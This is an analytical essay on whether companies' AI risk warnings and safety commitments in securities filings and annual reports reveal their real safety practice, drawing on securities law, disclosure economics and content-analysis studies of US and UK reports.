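# Do investor-facing AI risk disclosures carry information about actual safety practice?

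## The documents, the legal duty and what counts as safety practice

Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors what could go wrong with their business, and many now include artificial intelligence among the risks. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, found that 4% of US public companies mentioned AI risk in their annual reports for 2020, and 43% in those for 2024. Researchers and regulators read these statements closely, partly because few laws require companies to tell the public what harm their AI systems might do. It is unclear how much the statements reveal about a company's conduct.

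*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) quotes examples of both warnings that something might go wrong and commitments, in which a company says what it does, or will do, to prevent harm. In its annual report of January 29, 2026, Meta warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". (Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own; prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in the text such a program reads.) Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a commitment in its AI Principles to go ahead with an AI system only where the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks.

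A reader with only such sentences to go on could not easily tell a careful company from a careless one. Meta's warning would be equally true of a company that attacks its own agents every night to find vulnerabilities and of one that has never tried. Alphabet's commitment would be false if nobody at the company did the weighing, but an outsider has no easy way to find out. Meta's warning is in a filing that the law requires, while Alphabet's commitment is in a policy that the company chose to publish.

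### Who writes the documents, and who can sue over them

The main US document is the 10-K, the annual report that domestic public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Its Business section describes what the company does, and its Risk Factors section (Item 1A) lists the risks. Companies also make statements to investors in several other places, and the legal consequences of a false statement vary considerably depending on where it appears.

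| Document | Who writes it, and for whom | Consequence of a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 10-K | Management and its lawyers, for investors and the SEC | SEC enforcement, private suits, in grave cases prosecution |
| 8-K | The same people, usually within four business days of a significant event | Much the same, though liability is lighter for some items, such as earnings releases |
| S-1 | The company, its bankers and lawyers, for buyers in a first public sale of shares | The strictest: buyers need not prove any intent to deceive |
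| UK annual report | The directors, for shareholders; it describes the "principal risks and uncertainties" | Investors must show that a senior manager knew of the falsehood or was reckless |
| Earnings call | Executives speaking to analysts | Private suits, with easy protection for forecasts |
| Sustainability report | Specialist staff, for investors, customers and campaigners | Largely voluntary in the US; suits are possible if the report misleads investors |
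| Shareholder letter | The chief executive, for shareholders | Private suits, as for other public statements |

Two American provisions explain most of the differences. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares sue over a material falsehood in the registration statement, even if the company made an honest mistake. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers almost anything a company tells the market, but a private plaintiff has to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), holding that a private suit over misleading statements can rest on a half-truth but not on silence alone. A company that never mentions an AI risk may therefore be less likely to face such a suit than one that describes the risk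 incompletely.

The S-1 also differs in that SEC staff review it before the public can buy shares. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, announced in June that it had confidentially submitted a draft, which it said gave it the option to go public after the review.

Shareholder letters are at the other end, where the rules are looser. They usually open the illustrated annual report that companies send to shareholders alongside the 10-K. Beyoud (2026), in *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals*, calls this the "glossy report". In September 2026 the SEC proposed dropping the requirement to share it, arguing that the 10-K already contains the financial information. Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency* objects that glossy reports are easier to find and read than the 10-K and sometimes contain information the 10-K lacks.

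### The duty to disclose material risks

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the text of filings, governs the Risk Factors section. According to FindLaw's *(Item 105) Risk factors*, a company must discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in it "speculative or risky" and explain concisely how each one affects the company or its securities. The rule discourages listing risks that could apply to any company, and any that are included must go at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the section is longer than fifteen pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

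A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold. For an uncertain event, the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on the event's probability and magnitude, considered against the company's activity as a whole. A 5% chance of losing $200 million, for example, has an expected cost of $10 million. That is a fifth of a year's profit for a company that earns $50 million, but one ten-thousandth for a company that earns $100 billion. The same AI failure, with the same victims, can therefore be material for the first company and immaterial for the second. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest this is one reason some of the largest technology companies leave certain AI harms out of their filings.

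Item 105 requires companies to warn investors about risks, but not to say what they do about them. SEC rules from 2023 do require companies to report on their governance and risk management for cybersecurity, but the SEC has declined to write special rules for AI. Its 2024 climate rules, the nearest parallel, would have required companies to describe their risk management and targets. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes the SEC's plan to withdraw all of those rules. So a company that describes its AI safeguards in a 10-K has generally chosen to do so.

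Even as a list of warnings, the risk factors section is not what its designers intended. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, supported the 2005 rule that brought risk factors into annual reports. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, recalls that he and his colleagues expected two or three pages on what worries management most. Risk factors are now among the longest parts of the average 10-K, and he calls them "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". The fifteen-page threshold, which dates from 2020, did little to shorten the section. Many companies kept their long sections and added a summary at the front, and at many large companies the section grew.

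The duty to disclose risk factors may soon shrink. In May 2026 the SEC proposed lighter rules for about 81% of public companies, which together account for only 6.5% of the market value of publicly held shares, according to the SEC's *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026). The proposal would end mandatory risk factors in annual and quarterly reports, according to National Law Review. Most technology giants are too large to qualify, but under the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), every newly public company would get the lighter treatment for at least five years, whatever its size. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC opposing the plan in its current form, notes that it would cover GE Vernova, whose publicly held shares are worth $144 billion. If the SEC adopts the rule as proposed, a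 frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) would still have to write risk factors for its S-1, but could then leave them out of its 10-Ks for five years.

It might well keep them anyway, because warnings are useful to the company that writes them.

### How warnings protect forecasts

In 1995 Congress gave companies a defence, or "safe harbour", against private suits over forward-looking statements. Under section 78u-5 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, a company escapes liability if it labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could cause a different outcome. It also escapes liability if the plaintiff cannot prove that the executive behind the statement actually knew it was false. According to a congressional report from the time, quoted by Paul, Weiss, courts applying the first test should examine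 only the cautionary language, not the speaker's state of mind. On that reading, an adequate warning can protect a company from liability for a forecast that the speaker never believed.

To be protected on an earnings call, an executive need only say that a remark is forward-looking and that results may differ, and point listeners to a readily available document with the full cautions. The Risk Factors section of the latest 10-K can serve as that document, so one list of warnings can protect a year of optimistic remarks. Atkins asks whether risk factors exist to help management communicate with investors or to set up a legal defence. If they exist for legal defence, he suggests, the SEC could shield companies from liability for leaving out widely publicised events that affect nearly everyone, and companies might then stop listing them.

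The safe harbour can also protect commitments, because its definition of a forward-looking statement includes management's "plans and objectives" for future operations. "We will test every model before release" is arguably a plan, and so open to the defence, whereas "We test every model before release" describes present practice, which a plaintiff can compare with what the company was doing at the time. The statute also creates no duty to update a forward-looking statement, so a promise can remain in an old document long after the company has changed its plans. The defence applies only against private plaintiffs, so the SEC can still act, and it does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A promise in a first S-1 is therefore subject to strict liability without the safe harbour's protection. A company can also mislead investors by warning of something as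 hypothetical when it has already happened.

### Harm to investors and harm to other people

All of this law serves investors, so it can miss serious harm to other people when the company itself loses little. Allmendinger and colleagues describe two incidents from November 2024 that differ in this respect. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, which could plausibly lead to a lawsuit against Alphabet or lost customers. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which threatened their revenue and the freedom of the press. This was a disaster for the outlets, but it is hard to see what it cost Alphabet.

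Under financial materiality, the American standard, a company has to disclose only what matters to investors. Its supporters argue that harm to others eventually hurts the company too, through fines, litigation or lost sales, so a report on financial risk will cover it. Supporters of impact materiality reply that some harms never affect the company's finances, and that companies should report those too. A double materiality standard requires companies to report both what matters to investors and how they affect others. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards take this approach, though none of their ten topics is specifically about AI.

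The choice of standard affects how to interpret an omission. A company that omits a serious public harm from its 10-K may still have complied fully with the law. The omission is evidence about which harms the company expects to pay for, and only indirectly about how much care it takes.

### Exposure and safety practice

Safety practice means what a company does to prevent AI harm: testing, security, monitoring, incident response and safety research. Exposure means how much AI harm a company's business could cause or suffer, however careful the company is. The two are easy to confuse because both affect a company's warnings and incidents.

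Suppose one company runs a chatbot with 100 million users and causes one recorded harm for every 10 million of them, while a second has a million users and causes one for every 500,000. The first company has ten recorded incidents and the second has two, but the first is twenty times safer per user. If a study found that the first company had longer warnings and later had more incidents, it would show that the warnings track exposure, but not whether they reflect how careful the company is. Some investors want to know about both. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports that Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, thinks the most helpful information about risks common to many industries is how a particular company is exposed and what contingency plans it has.

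Outsiders can rarely observe safety practice directly, so anyone comparing a company's disclosures with its conduct must use proxies. Three are available, but each also partly reflects the company's exposure to AI risk.

Later incidents are the most direct evidence of safety practice. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm, and three public collections record them: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Editors curate the first two, while the third groups news reports. Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents from these collections, covering 2016 to September 2026. The collections depend on press coverage, so they miss incidents no journalist noticed and give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies. They also define incidents differently and do not always assign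 responsibility in a useful way. For example, one lists the hackers who exploited a Meta AI system as its "deployers", alongside Meta. Official reports will not fill these gaps, because the EU's AI Act sends reports of serious incidents to the authorities and not to the public. In addition, 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involve no company registered with the SEC, so there is no filing to compare them with. OpenAI, still private during the study, had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

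Security practice leaves different evidence. Companies must report material cyberattacks on Form 8-K, outside firms scan internet-facing systems for outdated software, and auditors certify companies against published standards. These sources show more about a company's external defenses than its internal controls. A scan cannot show how many employees can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), and an undetected theft appears in no record. A company may also have no recorded breaches only because it had nothing worth stealing.

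Safety research output is the easiest to count. It includes papers, published test results, and the model cards in which developers describe a model's testing and limits. But a developer can publish a method and never apply it to its products, or do careful work that it keeps private for security or commercial reasons. The research may also focus on the wrong risks. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a comparison of model cards with recorded incidents, which found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. Most companies that warn about AI in a 10-K do not develop models. A bank that buys a chatbot from a supplier may test it thoroughly and watch it closely without publishing a paper, so research output can help distinguish between frontier developers but is almost no use for assessing the bank.

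## When a warning or promise should tell investors anything

An investor who cannot see how a company tests its AI must judge the company partly by what it tells the market. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, usually using job applicants or used cars as examples. In their models, a statement carries information only if different kinds of companies would choose different statements. Their choices depend on what they must spend or give up to make each statement and on whether anyone can check it.

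### Why a company might disclose everything

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the most optimistic result. Suppose a box can hold up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are in it, and the law forbids lying. A seller who writes "at least six" on the label must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". A seller who writes nothing must have an empty box. Buyers therefore assume the worst that the label allows, and the seller does best by giving the true number. Economists call this unravelling. The best sellers disclose, the next best must then disclose to separate themselves from the rest, and so on until only the worst are silent.

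By this logic, a company with a good safety record would publish it. It might report that outside testers attacked its AI agent 1,000 times and got through 12 times. Investors would then be right to suspect a rival that published nothing.

Warnings are harder to explain as attempts to persuade investors, because they are bad news. Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's *Risk Disclosures with Asymmetric Information and Costly Investment in Information Technology* models a manager who may know how uncertain the company's future cash flows are and can choose whether to reveal it. In the model, managers disclose the risk only when they know it is low. If companies discussed AI risk only to persuade investors, only the safe ones would discuss it, and they would publish reassuring figures. Real risk factors are mostly lists of dangers, so companies must have some other reason for writing them.

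Unravelling also requires claims that someone can check. Grossman's counterexample is a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which no patient can verify because "best" is too vague. "We develop AI responsibly" is also too vague to verify. But a court could check "We release no model until an outside laboratory has tested it" against the company's records.

### Why companies can still keep quiet

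Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure lets companies withhold bad news without investors assuming the worst. In a simplified version with Grossman's apples, suppose that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and that labelling a box costs the seller the value of ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then leave the box unlabelled, and buyers pay for ten, the average of the unlabelled boxes. A seller with exactly 20 would end up with the value of ten apples whether or not they labelled the box. (Verrecchia's own model assumed risk-averse investors, and *Discretionary disclosures to risk-averse traders* later found that his assumed price for a silent company was inconsistent with what such investors would pay.) An AI developer might withhold detailed security results because publishing them would help attackers or competitors. Its silence is therefore weaker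 evidence of poor security than silence from a company that publishing would not harm.

Investors may also be unsure whether the company knows the answer. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business. One of his explanations, as Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter restate it, is that a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Suppose half of the apple sellers have never counted their apples and cannot prove it. An unlabelled box may then belong to a seller who never counted, so buyers will pay for about 41 apples, and every seller who has counted fewer than that will keep quiet. If only a tenth of sellers had not counted, the threshold would fall to about 24.

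This problem is probably severe in AI, where many companies have barely tested the systems they use. Investors can't tell a company with alarming test results from one that ran no tests if neither discloses anything. Managers can also choose whether to measure the risk at all. In Jorgensen and Kirschenheiter's model, managers who can pay for information about risk disclose it only if both the risk and the cost of measuring it are low enough.

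Companies can also hide unfavourable facts when readers can absorb only a few. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) derives the unravelling result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not falsify them. It then assumes that the buyer can absorb only a few facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. If a developer ran ten equally important safety tests and published scores of 96, 94 and 91, a sensible reader who knew there were ten tests would conclude that the other seven scores were no higher than 91. But outsiders often do not know how many tests a developer ran.

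### Promises that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk when it is free to make and impossible to verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry some information, but only in broad categories, and that it is more informative when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer.

In an invented example, companies have safety scores from 0 to 100, every score is equally likely, and each company wants investors to believe its score is 10 points higher than it is. Investors would discount any exact figure, but companies can credibly call themselves "low" or "high" if the dividing line is at 30. Investors who hear "low" guess 15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" guess 65. A company that scores 30 wants them to guess 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two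 words. Companies below 30 prefer "low", and those above it prefer "high". If companies wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, no dividing line would work, and investors should ignore their claims.

A company that sells shares usually wants investors to think as highly of it as possible, so its general commitments to safety should be nearly worthless as evidence if nobody can check them. A general warning that AI "may cause harm" is no easier to check.

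*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which nobody can lie with cheap-talk models, in which lying carries no penalty. Securities filings fall somewhere between the two, because an executive can lie in a 10-K but may be penalized for it. The same commitment should therefore be more credible in an S-1, where liability is strictest, than in a policy on the company's website, and more credible when it describes present practice than when it describes a plan.

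### What makes a promise believable

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when an employer can learn anything from an applicant's education. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 unit and another produces 2, and a given amount of education takes the first group twice as much effort. Suppose an employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education, and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers would earn 1 more by studying, but the effort would be as bad for them as losing 1.5 in pay, so they don't study. For the more productive workers, the effort is only as bad as losing 0.75, so they study. The employer can then tell the groups apart, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If education took both groups the same effort, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

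A warning fails Spence's test because writing one takes a lawyer about the same few hours at a careful company as at a careless one. Some commitments pass, such as a promise to let outside testers publish whatever they find. That promise poses little risk to a company that has already fixed its vulnerabilities, but it could ruin one that has not. However, the difficulty of making a commitment must depend on the trait investors want to learn about. Spence notes that a signal may be informative for some jobs and not for others. If a security certificate is expensive mainly for small companies, investors will be able to use it to identify large companies rather than careful ones.

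Grossman's second solution is a warranty. A car buyer cannot easily inspect how well a car is built, but can tell when it breaks down, so a maker of good cars can promise to pay for breakdowns. An AI supplier could similarly promise to cover its customers' losses if an agent leaked their data. If each leak cost a customer $1 million, the promise would cost an average of $10,000 per customer for a supplier with a 1% chance of a leak, and $50,000 for one with a 5% chance.

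Investors would learn little from such a promise about harm to people who are not customers. Grossman also assumed that the buyer cannot affect the chance of a breakdown, but a company that deploys an agent can affect it by deciding which files the agent can open. A careful supplier may therefore have good reason to offer only partial cover.

### Selective good news and the threat of an audit

Companies can also mislead investors with true statements. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, define greenwash as disclosing good news about a company's environmental or social performance without fully disclosing the bad. They quote a complaint that the cruise line Royal Caribbean promoted its advanced wastewater treatment when only 3 of its 26 ships had it. An AI developer would be doing the same if it published the safety tests its model passed and omitted the ones it failed.

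In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a company has two activities, each of which may succeed or fail, and its manager may or may not learn the results. An activist sometimes audits the company and punishes it for reporting a success while hiding a failure. The activist punishes the hypocrisy, not the failure. They think this is realistic because activists denounced BP, which advertised its efforts on climate change, while Exxon, a vocal sceptic, attracted less attention.

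The threat of an audit deters greenwash, but it also makes some companies say less. Companies with low expected performance disclose more under pressure, while some with high expected performance stop disclosing. So an AI developer that stops publishing safety results after public criticism has not necessarily become less careful. The amount a company discloses also need not rise steadily with the quality of its conduct, so a study that tests for a straight-line relationship could miss a real one.

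Lyon and Maxwell also find that good internal management systems discourage greenwash by companies with poor expected performance. Such systems make managers more likely to know the results, so ignorance becomes a less believable excuse for not disclosing them. An AI company with a public record of systematic testing would have the same difficulty explaining missing results.

The model does not cover general warnings, but a company that advertises its successes has an obvious reason to add them, because they make the report look balanced without admitting any particular failure.

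### Why fear of lawsuits pushes every company to warn

Companies volunteer bad news because warnings give them legal protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a warning costs $5,000 to write and would save a company $10 million if an AI failure led to a lawsuit. A careful company with a 1% chance of such a suit saves $100,000 on average by warning, and a careless one with a 5% chance saves $500,000. The careless company saves more, but both should warn, as should any company whose chance of a suit is above 0.05%.

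Companies might hesitate to warn about AI risks for fear of alarming investors, especially if they would be among the first to do so. Once most of their competitors have warned, investors learn little from another warning and the share price should barely react, so even reluctant companies have no reason to stay silent. The rule against generic risk factors does little to prevent generic warnings, since a company can comply by moving them to the end of the risk factor section.

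The risk of lawsuits encourages companies to include warnings but discourages precise commitments. A plaintiff can check a specific statement about present practice, so a cautious lawyer will delete it or make it vaguer. We should therefore expect filings to contain many warnings and few precise commitments, and a precise commitment that survives legal review deserves more attention.

A warning can still be informative if its wording is unusual. A lawyer who knows about a near miss may insist on describing that particular failure, and a company with no such history would have little reason to write the same sentence.

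### How far a warning should change an investor's estimate

The likelihood ratio measures how much a statement reveals about whether a company has some trait. It is the share of companies with the trait that make the statement, divided by the share of companies without the trait that make it. If the shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and the statement is what Milgrom calls neutral news, which should not change anyone's beliefs.

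The table below applies this to 1,000 invented companies, of which 100 will have an AI incident in the following year. The total shares disclosing AI risks, 12% and 72%, match those of large US companies in 2023 and 2025, but the split between companies with and without an incident is made up.

| Invented example | When few companies warn | When most companies warn |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from the 100 companies heading for an incident | 30 (30%) | 80 (80%) |
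| Warnings from the other 900 | 90 (10%) | 639 (71%) |
| All companies that warn | 120 (12%) | 719 (72%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 1.13 |
| Chance of an incident if a company warns | 25% | 11% |
| Chance of an incident if it does not | 8% | 7% |

An investor who knows nothing else about a company estimates a 10% chance of an incident. In the first case, a warning raises that estimate to 25%, because 30 of the 120 companies that warn will have an incident. In the second, a warning raises it only to about 11%, even though far more of the companies that will have an incident have warned. Warnings lose most of their value in the second case because so many companies that won't have an incident also give them, though the absence of a warning becomes slightly more reassuring.

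Part of this result does not depend on the invented split. If 72% of companies warn and 10% will have an incident, a warning is most informative when every company that will have an incident warns. Even then, only 100 of every 720 companies that warn would have one, or about 14%. If 12% warn, the limit is 83%. A researcher who records only whether a 2025 filing mentions AI risk therefore cannot find that the mention is strong evidence of a rare event. Any strong evidence would have to come from the wording or from the companies that did not warn.

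The same calculation works for commitments. Suppose half of all companies are careful. If 97% of careful companies and 95% of careless ones promise "responsible AI", the promise raises the chance that a company is careful from 50% to 50.5%. If 40% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones publish every result from an outside tester, publishing the results raises that chance from 50% to 89%.

### When warnings reveal exposure but not care

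Even a warning that predicts incidents may reveal nothing about safety practice. The next table also describes 1,000 invented companies. Those with high exposure warn 80% of the time and those with low exposure warn 20% of the time, whether they are careful or careless.

| Invented group | Companies | Companies that warn | Incidents among those that warn | Incidents among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
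| High exposure, careful | 200 | 160 | 16 | 4 |
| High exposure, careless | 200 | 160 | 48 | 12 |
| Low exposure, careful | 300 | 60 | 1 | 4 |
| Low exposure, careless | 300 | 60 | 3 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 440 | 68 | 32 |

Of the 440 companies that warn, 68 (15%) have an incident, compared with 32 (6%) of the 560 that do not warn. A study that compared only these totals would find that warnings predict incidents quite well. Yet exactly half of the companies in each group are careful, and within each row, companies that warn have incidents at the same rate as companies that do not. An investor can use the warning to identify companies that are heavily exposed to AI, which may be worth knowing, but could learn much of that from a description of the business.

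A study might also find no relationship between warnings and incidents even though the warnings did reflect care. Careful companies may warn more because they test more and so find more that could go wrong. Among companies with equal exposure, those that warn more would then have fewer incidents, which could cancel out the effect of exposure when all companies are compared together.

### What a valid test has to hold constant

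A test of whether disclosures reveal safety practice should therefore compare companies with similar exposure. Industry and revenue are only rough measures of exposure. Better ones would be how many people use a company's AI systems, what the systems can do without human approval, and whether the company builds models or buys them. A study of whether investors can predict losses needs these controls less, because both exposure and carelessness cause losses.

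The comparison should also be within the same year and type of document, because warnings were rarer in 2023 than in 2025 and legal risk varies by document type. Warnings can become less informative over time, as cybersecurity warnings did after 2011. The disclosure must come before the incident, and the study has to account for earlier incidents, because a company that warns about a failure already in the news tells investors nothing new.

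Comparisons of incident counts should also account for press attention and monitoring. A company that monitors its systems well may record failures that a careless one never notices, so counting incidents alone could make the careful company look worse. Combining incident counts with direct evidence of practice, such as security tests or internal records, would reduce this problem.

Warnings and commitments need separate tests, because a study that combined them into one count of "AI disclosure" could average two opposite effects. Researchers would ask whether a warning helps predict incidents beyond what the company's exposure already predicts. For a commitment, they would ask whether the company kept it, and whether the company took more care than similar companies that made no such commitment.

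Such a study also needs enough incidents. In the example with 1,000 companies, the gap between 80% and 71% is about twice what chance alone would typically produce, so a researcher could just about detect it. With 500 companies and 50 incidents, roughly the scale of a study of the largest US companies, the gap would be only one and a half times what chance would typically produce in a sample that size. Most researchers would report no significant difference, even though a real one existed.

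## What filings, sustainability reports and shareholder letters say about AI risk

To compare AI warnings with incidents, researchers first have to find the warnings in the about 7,000 annual reports that US public companies file each year. They usually do this by content analysis, which means sorting passages into categories according to written rules and then counting them. They have found that AI warnings spread very quickly after 2022, but that few companies describe in any detail what they do to prevent harm.

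### How researchers turn text into numbers

A content analysis usually starts with a keyword search. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched US 10-Ks for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot", but not "large language model", so they would have missed a sentence that used only that phrase. Broader lists produce false matches. Jaworski and Sutton (2026) point out in *The AI Risk Observatory* that "ML" can mean megalitres in a water company's report, and that "LLM" can refer to a director's law degree.

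The researchers then extract each match with enough surrounding text to make sense of it. People or language models code each passage by giving it labels from a fixed list. The labels might show, for example, whether a passage describes a risk and, if so, whether the risk is legal or technical.

To check that the labels do not depend on who assigns them, two people can code the same passages separately. Two of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues agreed on 90% of sentences about whether each described a legal risk, and on 95.5% about whether it described a reputational risk. The figure for reputation is less impressive than it looks. Few sentences mention reputation, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would usually agree by luck. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

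kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published results imply chance agreement of about 50% for legal risks, so the observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. For reputational risks, chance agreement was about 82%, so kappa was lower, at 0.75.

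When a language model labels passages, researchers compare its labels with a person's. Recall is the share of the passages the person labelled as risks that the model also labelled as risks. Precision is the share of the passages the model labelled as risks that the person also labelled as risks. If a passage can have several labels, researchers can use the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of labels both assigned divided by the number that either assigned. If the person assigned "cybersecurity" and the model assigned "cybersecurity", "reputation" and "regulation", the similarity is one third.

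### US companies warn mostly about laws and competitors

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the share of US public companies mentioning AI among their risks rose from 4% to 43%, almost entirely after 2022. The share that mentioned AI in the Business section rose much less, from 12% for 2020 to nearly 25% for 2024. In the filings for 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the Business section, and 7% did the reverse.

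A company can face AI risk without using AI, for example from criminals who use it to write phishing emails. But a gap between disclosed AI risk and AI use would also appear if lawyers were adding warnings as easy legal protection.

The 43% figure counts any company that used an AI keyword in its Risk Factors section, which is a loose test. When the researchers read 495 AI-related sentences closely, they discarded 51 as headings or vague remarks such as "we use AI". Many of the remaining sentences had little to do with safety.

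The close reading covered 50 companies: the ten largest US technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time without mentioning it in their Business section. On average, a filing had 11 sentences about legal risks, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, eight about competition, five about harm to society, and two about reputation. Some of the competition warnings are about adopting AI too slowly, so a company could count as having disclosed an AI risk even if that concern led it to release an untested chatbot.

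The sentences about harm to society were mostly about criminals' use of AI and leaks of private data. None of the 50 companies warned that AI might displace workers, damage the environment or develop dangerous capabilities. Companies outside the technology industry were more likely than the technology giants to mention AI's technical limits, such as bias and unreliability, even though the giants build many of the systems.

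The technology giants often attributed harms to other people, such as those who supply faulty data or misuse a model, and rarely to their own decisions. Meta warned that it may lack "insight into, or control over, the practices of third parties" that use AI. The warning is accurate, because Meta has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. But Meta also decides which models to release and how to test them first, and the warning doesn't cover either decision. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not count how often companies shift responsibility in this way, so their finding is an impression from careful reading.

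A few companies were more forthcoming. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, admitted that neither its sponsor nor the businesses it invests in can fully validate how AI turns inputs into outputs. Cognizant, an IT services company, wrote that new AI applications require "significant investment to test for security, accuracy, bias, and other variables". This comes close to describing safety practice, but Cognizant is warning investors that testing could reduce its profit margins, and the statement does not show how much testing it does.

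### Few UK companies describe their safeguards

Jaworski and Sutton tried to measure this lack of detail. With funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, they collected 9,821 annual reports that 1,362 UK companies published between 2020 and April 2026. A keyword search found 24,189 passages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model labelled each passage by whether it described the company's own use of AI, a risk, a supplier or a past harm. It also sorted the risks into ten categories and rated how substantive each passage was.

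The researchers wrote these examples to illustrate the ratings:

| Rating | Example | What the reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | What could go wrong, and what the company does about it |
| Moderate | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | Which systems the rules affect, and what the company does about it |
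| Substantive | "We allocated £5M to bring three high-risk AI systems into conformity" with the EU's AI Act by the third quarter of 2025 | Whether the company spent the money, and whether the systems are safer |

A substantive passage combines a specific warning with a concrete commitment. One example is a lender that warns its model may be unreliable and therefore requires a person to review every AI credit decision above £50,000. A plan with a deadline also qualifies, so a company can earn the top rating for something it has not yet done.

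In 2025, 41.2% of reports contained a warning about AI, up from 2.8% in 2020, but only 4.3% of all reports had a warning rated substantive. Among the 643 reports with a warning, 11% were rated boilerplate, 78.5% moderate and 10.4% substantive. The share of reports with any warning has quadrupled since 2023, while the share of warnings rated substantive has stayed at about 10%, so companies have not become noticeably more specific as the subject has become familiar.

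The 4.3% figure probably understates how many reports contain at least one substantive passage, because each report receives the most common rating among its passages. A report with three moderate passages and one detailed account of how the company tests its chatbot would count as moderate, although the detailed account is what an investor should look for.

Jaworski and Sutton suggest several reasons for the vagueness. Boards may not yet have the expertise or internal data to be specific, or they may mention AI mainly to show regulators that they are aware of it. They may also fear that details would create legal liability or alarm investors. A change to the UK Corporate Governance Code could help distinguish between these explanations. For financial years starting in 2026 or later, boards that apply the Code must declare whether their material internal controls have worked. If boards check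 their AI controls for this purpose and still write vaguely about them, a lack of expertise or data will be a less plausible explanation than fear of the consequences of disclosure.

The absence of an AI warning is no easier to interpret than its presence. On AIM, London's market for smaller companies, 30.4% of reports in 2025 described the company's use of AI but only 6.4% contained a warning about it. On the Main Market, the figures were 55.6% and 57.8%. AIM companies have lighter governance rules and fewer staff to write reports, so they could easily warn less often than Main Market companies even if they faced similar risks. Among data infrastructure companies, 11 of 20 reports described using AI and only two mentioned AI as a risk.

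Companies almost never report AI harm that has already happened. The model flagged nine passages in seven reports, and the researchers read them and found that five, in four reports, described real harm. Jaworski and Sutton think this reflects where companies report incidents, not how often incidents occur. A keyword search would also miss a failure if the company described it without mentioning that AI caused it. Studying incidents requires other records, such as the public incident databases that Allmendinger and colleagues matched with filings.

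The labels are reliable enough to show the overall trend. On 474 passages coded by a person, the model found 97% of those that described a risk, and 82% of the passages it flagged did describe one. It did much worse at sorting risks into categories, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33. A ranking of the most common AI risks in UK reports therefore deserves less confidence than the growth in warnings.

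The validation has other weaknesses. Only one person coded the passages, and labels that differed from the model's could then be revised, which may have raised the measured agreement. All the passages came from large companies' reports from 2023 and 2024. The researchers give no agreement figure for the ratings of substance, on which the 4.3% depends. In the validation set, the model wrongly flagged 40 of the 474 passages as past harms. At that rate it would have flagged about 2,000 passages in the full collection, but it flagged nine. The version they validated may therefore have differed from the one that produced their results.

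### Why the counts differ

Other counts for the same period are much higher. According to The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, the share of S&P 500 companies that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. In *Their capital at risk*, a report for the British research organisation Autonomy Institute, Greaves (2025) found that 76% of S&P 500 companies had added or expanded AI warnings within a year.

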